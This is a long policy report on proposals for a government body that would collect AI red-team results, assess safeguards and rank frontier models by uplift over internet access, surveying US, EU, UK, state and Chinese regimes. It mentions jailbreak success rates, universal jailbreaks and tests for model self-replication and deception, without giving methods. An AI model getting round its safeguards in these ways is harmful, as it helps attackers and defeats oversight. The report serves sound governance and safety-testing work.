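# A central government body to collect AI red-team results and rank models by risk

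## What the proposed body would do

AI companies test their most capable systems for dangerous abilities before release, and they mostly decide for themselves how much to tell the public about the results. One proposal is for a national government to set up a central body that would collect adversarial test results from developers, assess developers' safeguards against misuse, and rank models by how much dangerous activity they make possible beyond what a person with an internet connection could already manage.

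No known institution does all three, but some do parts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests unreleased models that developers hand over voluntarily, as Rozen and Godoy reported in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs its own tests, but says they are not "government safety certificates".

Adversarial testing is usually called red-teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it in its glossary as a systematic search, by dedicated people or teams, for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. With AI, this often means looking for inputs that make a model behave badly. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A countermeasure, or safeguard, is anything that reduces the harm a model can do, such as trained refusals,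 filters, account checks or a limited release.

Ranking needs two more terms. In this report, the baseline is what a person could achieve with ordinary internet access but without the model being tested. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than at baseline. When the task is harmful, many authors call uplift "marginal risk".

### Why the idea arose

The proposal responds to a problem that became visible in 2023, when developers were testing whether their models could help with biological weapons but publishing only brief conclusions, without the data. One example is Anthropic's July 2023 blog post, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*. Over six months, Anthropic and leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of a model, using an interface without the monitoring that applied to ordinary users. They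 concluded that a model without countermeasures could speed up a bad actor's work "relative to solely having internet access", and could enable some tasks the person could not otherwise do. Anthropic thought both effects were probably small at the time but growing fast, with real danger possible in two to three years. It also found that changes in training reduced harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to extract the long chains of expert information needed for an attack.

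Anthropic's account covers all three of the proposed body's tasks in outline. The company was briefing governments on its findings, reported on its countermeasures, compared the model with the internet, and asked for new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations. It gave readers no numerical result. It called the details highly sensitive and listed a measured comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run.

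This left outsiders with little to check. In *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) reviewed the evidence behind a policy paper on open AI models. After reading Anthropic's post, 1a3orn still did not know how small "small" was, whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge online, or whether a few textbooks would have closed the gap. 1a3orn accepted Anthropic's judgement as some evidence, but thought it was no basis for a law.

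A commenter from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, replied that people in the field often hold evidence they think is dangerous to share. Such evidence is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. 1a3orn answered that an organisation seeking laws based on secret evidence must be above reproach and should pay trusted opponents to check its work. Both can be right, in which case it would be useful to have a reviewer who is allowed to read evidence withheld from the public and has no model to sell.

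Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the documents that developers publish with new models. Benchmarks, question sets that a computer can grade, made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can compare these scores across companies. For the other evaluations, Epoch AI found too little information to tell what the measured performance meant. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, likewise report that published red-team summaries are terse and rarely include a baseline. They add that companies measure uplift with incompatible methods, which makes their findings hard to compare.

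### One report, from the test to the scale

Suppose that a developer is about to release a frontier model, and wants to know whether it would help novices with a dangerous piece of laboratory work. (The case and its figures are imaginary.)

The developer makes the early decisions in a red-teaming campaign. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's campaigns ideally start by defining the risk, who poses it and who it could harm. The developer then chooses which version of the model to test. An early version without safeguards gives testers a first look at the model's underlying abilities, though it is clumsy to use and may understate what the finished model can do. If they test the finished product with all its filters running, they see what a customer would see.

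Testers must also decide how much elicitation to do, meaning how much effort, tooling and prompting to use to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that this takes 100 or more hours of work by subject experts and model experts together. A developer that stops after an afternoon will probably report a safer-looking model, and people reading the file will not know why unless it records the hours spent.

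The testers then write up their findings. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, a typical entry contains the prompt, the model's answer, a category, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester chose that level. A body that only receives this file has to accept every choice already made. It therefore has to set rules beforehand on model versions, testing hours, tools and format, because files from two developers will not be comparable otherwise.

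When a file of red-team results arrives, the body would decide whether it is complete and who may read it. Attackers could also use the prompts that got past the model's refusals, so there would presumably be a full version for cleared staff and a less detailed one for everyone else.

Next, the body needs a baseline, because a frightening answer from a model might also turn up in a web search. Suppose the developer has run this comparison too, with groups of 100 novices who attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and a second developer has done the same for a cyberattack.

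| Novices who succeed, out of 100 | Internet only | With model, countermeasures off | With model, countermeasures on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, laboratory task | 10 | 40 | 16 |
| Model B, cyberattack task | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Without countermeasures, Model A's uplift is 30 people in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues would express it as a ratio of 4, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a novel capability that calls for the highest level of scrutiny.

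These figures depend heavily on the baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers choose different ones. Some might compare Model A with last year's models instead of with the web. If one of those models already got 36 novices through the task, Model A adds only 4. If developers make this comparison every year, each release looks nearly harmless while the total number of novices who succeed climbs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this pattern to a frog in slowly heating water, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the method outright for successive releases of open models. Always using the internet as the baseline would avoid this problem in principle, but the internet changes too. One reader of 1a3orn's essay remarked that Google presumably has language models inside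 its search engine. The body would therefore have to specify which version of the internet it was using as the baseline, and from what year.

The body then judges the countermeasures. With Model A's switched on, 16 novices succeed, so the residual uplift, which is what remains with the countermeasures in place, is 6 in 100. Older fields of risk management similarly distinguish inherent risk, before mitigation, from residual risk, after it. The accuracy of the residual figure depends on how thoroughly testers attack the countermeasures. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, yet sophisticated attackers still get through about half the time if they have ten attempts. A score based on a single attempt would therefore make the countermeasures look more effective than they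 are.

Judging countermeasures can also improve them. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI's repairs included stronger monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks (general-purpose ways around the safeguards) that the institute had found.

If Model A is an open-weight model, the body should probably enter 40 instead of 16, because anyone can download the trained parameters and the developer cannot enforce safeguards afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that further training by users can weaken the model's original protections.

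The last decision is where to place each model on the scale, and the answer depends on the measure. Model B is more dangerous by the ratio with countermeasures on (3 against 1.6), but Model A is more dangerous by the number of extra people who succeed (6 against 2). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. That makes sense for deaths, but the table counts novices who complete two quite different tasks, and nobody can weigh six successes at one against two at the other without a view on how much damage each task could do.

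### Capability and risk

The table lists only capabilities, meaning what people can do with a model under test conditions. Risk also depends on who has access to the model, what they intend, what safeguards are in place and how bad the result would be. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm over a given period. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and adds up the results. The same model can therefore become riskier when the conditions of its deployment change.

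How long the road is from one to the other can be seen in Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI. Righetti looks at a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six parameters:

- how many people of a given type there are (biology PhDs, science graduates, everyone else)
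- what share of them could make the virus
- what share would be unable to avoid discovery or some other obstacle
- what share of those left would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many would die

An uplift test helps estimate the second parameter and perhaps the third, but not the fourth, which Righetti puts at roughly 0.3 in a million for biology PhDs with laboratory training.

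Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10 percentage points of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan the attack. Without further mitigations, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and estimated a somewhat lower chance, 0.6%. Righetti's 90% range for the 1% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, so even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave the risk uncertain by a factor of nearly 100.

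1a3orn had made a related point without the numbers. If knowledge is only a thousandth of the difficulty of building a biological weapon, and the rest is equipment and materials, then a model that supplies all the knowledge removes only that thousandth. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues instead that the real risk depends on whom the tools help most.

The body could therefore rank models by residual uplift, which it might be able to measure, or by risk, which would require estimates of intent that no developer has. Comparing models with internet access gives a ranking by residual uplift. A high rank would mean that a model helps people a good deal with something dangerous, but it would not show how many people want that help.

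### Four positions

People who agree that developers should test for dangerous abilities disagree about what a government should do with the results. Some want one public body to collect the reports, run its own tests and rank the models. Vaccaro and colleagues call for much of this, proposing shared infrastructure at national AI safety institutes to make uplift assessment routine, standardised and open to audit.

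Others want security agencies to carry out classified assessments. An August 2026 commentary in Semafor argued that the real use of government testing is to learn early what is coming, especially in cyber attack and defence, and that a government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway.

Supporters of a third arrangement want many independent evaluators to share the work, with no single official verdict. The quality of these evaluations would depend heavily on the access evaluators get. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) includes a commitment that developers would give evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and past results, and enough time and computing power to use them.

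The remaining position is that governments should not rate models at all, which is close to the White House's earlier hands-off policy. *US to evaluate upcoming models* attributes the shift towards scrutiny before release to a growing recognition that models can pose immediate risks to national security. Doubts about certification still give some support to the case against rating models. According to the same commentary in Semafor, there is little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as safe.

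## Who receives red-team results today

Most red-team results stay inside the company that made the model. How much a government sees depends on the country. The European Union requires developers to hand over results for the most capable models, while the United States and the United Kingdom rely on developers to share them voluntarily. California asks mainly for published summaries and reports of accidents. China makes developers test a chatbot before releasing it to the public, but mainly for forbidden content.

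The table sets the main recipients against the three tasks of the proposed body.

| Institution | Receives developers' test results | Judges countermeasures | Ranks models by added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, 2024 to January 2025 | Yes, by presidential order | Received descriptions of them | No |
| CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | Mostly runs its own tests, by agreement | Yes, without power to act | No |
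| AI Office (EU) | Yes, under law and a code of practice | Yes, and can demand changes | No |
| UK AISI | Mostly runs its own tests, by agreement | Yes, without power to act | No |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Summaries, for models in internal use | No | No |
| New York Department of Financial Services, from 2027 | Mainly incident reports | No | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for services open to the public | Yes, mainly refusals | No, services pass or fail |

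Some of these institutions have compared models with one another, but none publishes a ranking by uplift.

### The American reporting duty and its end

For about a year, American developers had to report to the Commerce Department under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and covered any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". Until the department wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

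Companies had to say what they were training, who held the finished model's parameters and how they protected them. They also had to hand over their red-team results. Until official testing guidance existed, the order named the dangers it wanted covered, which included:

- lowering the barrier for non-state groups to develop or use biological weapons
- finding and exploiting flaws in software
- the model copying or spreading itself

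The order required companies to report their red-team results and describe what they had done to improve them. This covered the proposed body's first task, collecting results, and provided information for its second, ranking models by risk. The order did not ask for a ranking or set a baseline.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump took office. The duty to report ended when Executive Order 14148 revoked the earlier order on 20 January 2025, a revocation recorded in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, Counsel Stack's annotated copy of the federal code.

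### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The remaining federal arrangements were voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms, which allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

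Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This differs from collecting red-team files because CAISI produces its own results, so it need not accept the developer's choices about testing. It seems to test models with their safeguards on as well, since ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions CAISI's experience testing both frontier models and their safeguards.

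The findings go to other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The taskforce began in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, among others. According to NIST, evaluators from across government can take part in the tests and give feedback through the taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

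Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement within a week. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cites people familiar with the matter, who said White House officials wanted it taken down while they completed an executive order on AI. The agreements appear to have survived. Some weeks later, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, a profile of CAISI's new acting director, still listed all five companies as working with the office.

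### What Washington publishes, and what it does with the results

CAISI used to publish some of its work. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart issued joint reports on two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, it published something closer to a ranking, a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This publicly compared the models' countermeasures, but it didn't establish how much of the information they gave was already available through a web search.

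CAISI's model reports stopped in June 2026, after officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to halt them while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect, the Hindustan Times reported. Under the order, agencies are to use classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). CAISI continued testing internally. Its model reports had still not resumed in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article. The article adds that Congress had begun asking why in August.

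Outsiders have also had trouble learning how the new arrangements work. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that even after the agreement, the administration declined to produce key documents on its voluntary testing framework.

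Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that neither federal agencies nor developers are legally required to heed CAISI's findings. It gives the example of the Commerce Department's 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, with little sign that the evaluations influenced it. If that account is right, having a capable tester does not ensure that a government will use its findings.

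The office has no statute of its own either. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the office in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

### What CAISSI means

From October 2026, news reports and government documents call CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls the office "recently renamed", and ABC News identifies it as the former CAISI.

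The new name almost certainly follows from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the order directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on websites, in reports and in other documents that are not statutes. The name change does not suggest that CAISSI tests a new kind of system or has gained any power over developers.

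It has stopped publishing assessments of particular models, but it still issues guidance on how to test them. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments by 22 February on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). This guidance may matter more to the proposed body than the name does, because a shared method would make developers' uplift results easier to compare, though developers would not be required to use it.

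CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models, have produced something closer to a ranking. Their benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop reports that they were generally about 50% accurate and that the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dual-use. Scale's researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

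These scores let readers compare 30 models on one subject, which is more than most public sources offer, but they don't amount to a ranking by uplift. FedScoop explains uplift in this context as help beyond what the user already knows, and a user who knows little chemistry may still be able to look it up. The accuracy scores also don't separate harmful uses from harmless ones.

NIST launched a separate programme for grading models, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as using exclusive data to grade performance in select areas. Withholding the data prevents developers from training their models on the answers, but the grades don't measure how dangerous a model is.

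### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day he signed the order on terminology, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces its four commitments. Each company is to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical threats
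- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing
- set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

If companies keep these promises, they will produce much of the evidence that the proposed body would need, including outside judgements of their countermeasures. But under the accord, each company's reports go to its own board. None of the four commitments calls for publishing the reports or giving the government a copy. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News. RedState, otherwise friendly to the initiative, noted that the accord does not say what standards the auditors should apply. Two auditors could therefore use quite different tests to approve two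 companies' safeguards.

This was deliberate policy. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. STL.News reports that it has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play, so its report should arrive in early 2027. None of the published accounts lists receiving or running model tests among its tasks.

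It could nonetheless lead to a new reporting duty. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* cites press accounts that the group's charter lets it consider a law requiring AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking attacks and cases where someone gets around a model's safety restrictions. In the autumn of 2026, CAISSI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, which include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov.

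Incident reports could only partly replace red-team results. A company files one only after something has gone wrong, and a model could give novices a lot of help with a weapon without causing an incident that its developer noticed.

### The state laws

Three American states have passed laws for frontier AI developers: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). California's was the first and has been in effect since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

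Such a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. In the report, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but must explain what kind of information it removed and why. The public is therefore the main recipient of test results in California, and receives them as summaries.

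The state's Office of Emergency Services receives narrower information. Large developers send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Most release-based schemes miss this risk, because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office is to publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incident reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

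SB 53 also contains a version of the internet baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if that information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. So developers in California have a legal reason to check what a web search would have turned up. But the clause exempts some dangers without requiring anyone to measure how much danger remains.

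New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office is to issue its own yearly reports, which could in principle compare developers, although the law does not require a ranking of models.

### Model reports in the European Union

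The EU's AI Act goes furthest, with special rules for general-purpose models that have "systemic risk". It presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must evaluate these models, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers.

Under the Act alone, much of this evidence would sit with the developer until the AI Office asked for it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns it into a regular delivery. A developer that signs the chapter on safety and security promises to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report has to contain:

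- a description of the model and how it behaves
- the developer's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the results of its evaluations, with random samples of inputs and outputs
- the safeguards in place and their limitations
- any reports by independent external evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none

With the samples, an official can read what the model wrote instead of relying on a tester's label of "low" or "medium". The developer must send the report unredacted unless national security law forbids it, and must keep it up to date. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days late.

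The reports must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes the weapons risk as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, which is close to the idea of uplift. It lists human uplift studies, red-teaming and benchmarks among the possible methods, and gives developers considerable freedom to choose. The AI Office may therefore receive an uplift study from one company and benchmark scores from another. It could judge each model on that evidence, but would struggle to rank the two.

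Signing the Code is optional. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model's interface or source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI has no comparable powers, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop sending it models.

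The public sees much less than the AI Office does. The Act protects confidential information and trade secrets, and the Code calls for signatories to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials hold the fullest set of test results of any government in the table, but European citizens have little more information than Americans about which models are more dangerous.

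### Voluntary access in the United Kingdom

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023 within its science and technology department and gave it no power to compel anyone. The institute tests models that developers choose to share, then tells the developer what it found and passes what it learns to other parts of government. Transformer reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to existing regulatory regimes.

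UK AISI's findings often reach the public through the developers. Companies publish a system card or model card with a new model, and Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI but none by CAISI. Transformer takes this as evidence that the British institute does the work better. That may be so, but cards record only what a company and a tester are willing to disclose, and some of CAISI's work is classified.

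Repairs like those OpenAI made after the institute's reports depend on both the developer and the institute wanting to cooperate. The developer gets expert help and some credibility, and the institute gets early access to models. A public ranking by danger would strain this cooperation, because the company ranked most dangerous would have a reason to withhold its next model.

### China's filing system

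China has a compulsory system with a different purpose. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, any provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, oversees the process and publishes lists of services that have completed it.

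TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out what the assessment involves, and a national standard has since built on it. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and when testers sample from it, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

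This is a numerical test of a countermeasure, with a pass mark and a penalty for refusing too much. The American and European rules contain nothing as specific. The risks on the list are mostly political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights, with little about help with weapons. The assessment also has no baseline, so a pass shows that a service refuses the right questions, but not whether users could easily have found the answers by searching.

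## The case for one public body that collects, tests and ranks

If an official wanted to know which of two new models would give a novice more help with a weapon, they would probably find no office with comparable evidence on both. Supporters of a central body want the government to collect red-team results in one place and decide beforehand what form they should take.

Developers lack this overview too. Each knows its own model in detail but can usually test a competitor's only from outside, with the safeguards on. So when a developer defends a release by saying that rival models can already do the same, it can only partly check that claim. A public body that had tested all the models could check it properly.

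A company may discover a dangerous ability months before it releases a model, and power companies or software makers could use those months to prepare if someone warned them. Incident reports cannot provide that warning. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point out that even the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, leaves out near misses and the risks experts foresee.

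Several groups have turned these arguments into designs, which differ mostly in what happens after a report arrives.

### Early warning for defenders

Researchers who find a flaw in a computer program often tell its maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts this practice to AI models. It uses the term "dual-use capability" for an ability that poses a serious risk to security or public safety but may also have defensive uses.

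Their system begins with finders, the people who first notice such an ability. These could be a company's own testers, government evaluators or independent researchers. Finders report to a coordinator inside the US government, either by choice or because the law requires it. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the noteworthy ones to defenders, the agencies and companies that can act on them. Agencies could protect weak points, developers could restrict the model, and firms that rent out computing power could add security. Ideally, all of this would happen before the public, and therefore attackers, heard about the ability.

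The comparison with software flaws is limited because a software maker can repair a flaw, while a model that can help design a virus may keep that ability for as long as someone has a copy. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone improves an open-source biological design tool in a way that meaningfully helps with pathogen design. Nobody could recall the tool, but an early report would let the government track progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures.

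The system depends on finders knowing what to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, without prompting, that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator if they feared punishment for staying silent, or report too little if they were unsure whether the law protected their reports. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want NIST or a non-governmental organisation to lead work on a common language for sorting reports, modelled on a scheme that American cyber officials use to prioritise software flaws.

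Such a scheme would rank reports by urgency but would not rank models. O'Brien and colleagues also don't specify how to measure a dangerous capability. They assume that evaluation methods exist and will improve, so their coordinator could pass on many reports without being able to compare their results.

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for Congress, proposes much the same structure and includes a budget for it. The coordinator would be an office in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. Companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to send the office a full account of their dual-use evaluations and details of their safeguards and the computing power they used.

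The memo follows one imaginary report through the system:

1. During development, a company finds that its model can discover and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems without human help.
2. The company worries about attacks on critical infrastructure and reports the finding to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads on cyber threats to infrastructure.
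4. CISA confirms that the model can find certain flaws in some older systems. It then signs a priority contract with the developer and infrastructure companies, so that they can use the model to find those flaws and repair them.

This is probably the best argument for early reporting, because the ability that made the model dangerous also makes it useful to defenders, as long as they get it first.

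The Federation estimated that the office would need $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. That is $8,000 to $80,000 a report, which should cover reading and routing but not repeating many of the experiments. Working groups under agencies with relevant expertise, such as the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons, would check the reports. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the president and the National Security Council would become responsible for the response.

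The Federation of American Scientists chose BIS largely because it already received developers' reports under Executive Order 14110, but warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting requirement. It did so in January 2025, which weakened the case for BIS. The memo lists other possible hosts, including CISA and the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. Companies might report more readily to the institute because it belongs to NIST, which is not a regulator.

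### Who should see which results

A company has little reason to send its worst findings to an office that gives nothing back. To address this, Kolt and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, universities and policy institutes, propose that only developers that contribute information should receive information from others.

Kolt and colleagues divide the contents of a report by how commercially sensitive they are. Only government would see how a company builds and trains its models and what it plans to do with them. Government, participating developers and independent experts would all see evidence about risks, including red-team results and near misses, and how the company tries to reduce those risks. A developer could then learn from a competitor's failed safeguard without learning how the competitor trained its model. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information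 overlap in practice. A description of how a company trains its model to refuse harmful requests, for instance, is information about both safety and the product.

Kolt and colleagues also say that a government recipient must be able to protect highly sensitive information, understand the technical results, and act on them with adequate legal authority and staff. It must also have reasons to act impartially. CAISI has the technical knowledge but little authority. They expect that governments will need considerable time to develop all of these qualities together, and suggest that different bodies may suit different information, such as a cybersecurity agency for cyber results and a biosecurity agency for biological ones.

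That suggestion weakens the case for sending all results to one body more than it weakens the case for a common scale. Specialist agencies could each score models in their own field under shared rules, and a small central office could publish the scores together.

### Testing by the government itself

All the designs so far rely mainly on what developers choose to test. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill proposed by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, is much tougher. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme of standardised, classified testing and require developers of advanced AI systems to take part. Developers would also have to hand over a system's code, training data and parameters if the department asked.

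The bill requires testers to use methods that match or exceed the jailbreaks they expect to see in the real world, and it requires red teams to have expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. Each developer would then receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures the department had evaluated.

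A developer that refused to take part could not release its system, even as open source, and would pay at least $1 million for every day it broke the rule. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part and handed over the required materials could release its system even after an alarming report.

Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, Congress would decide what to do about such cases after the evidence had been gathered. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent oversight system, based on the test results and covering matters such as certification and licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The evidence would concern the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", and the bill does not require the department to compare a model with the internet.

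The other route is to enlarge an existing office. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. This would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year. The memo gives CAISI's budget in mid-2025 as $10 million.

CAISI+ would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour such as deception. Its director would become the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks. The director could put threat assessments in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. This would shorten the path from test results to decisions, where CAISI's influence has seemed weakest.

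Much of the setup money would go on security. Some tests require a copy of the model itself, and a government computer holding several companies' best models would attract foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists thinks CAISI+ could not safely host models without adequate security, and proposes a facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by other states. The facility could be fairly small. The Federation's memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough for this kind of work, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one version of its Llama 3.1 model.

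The plan leaves legal powers for later. The White House would study whether existing laws allow the government to demand access to models or compel companies to report incidents, then tell Congress which powers are missing. Until then, CAISI+ would be better equipped than CAISI but would still depend on developers' cooperation.

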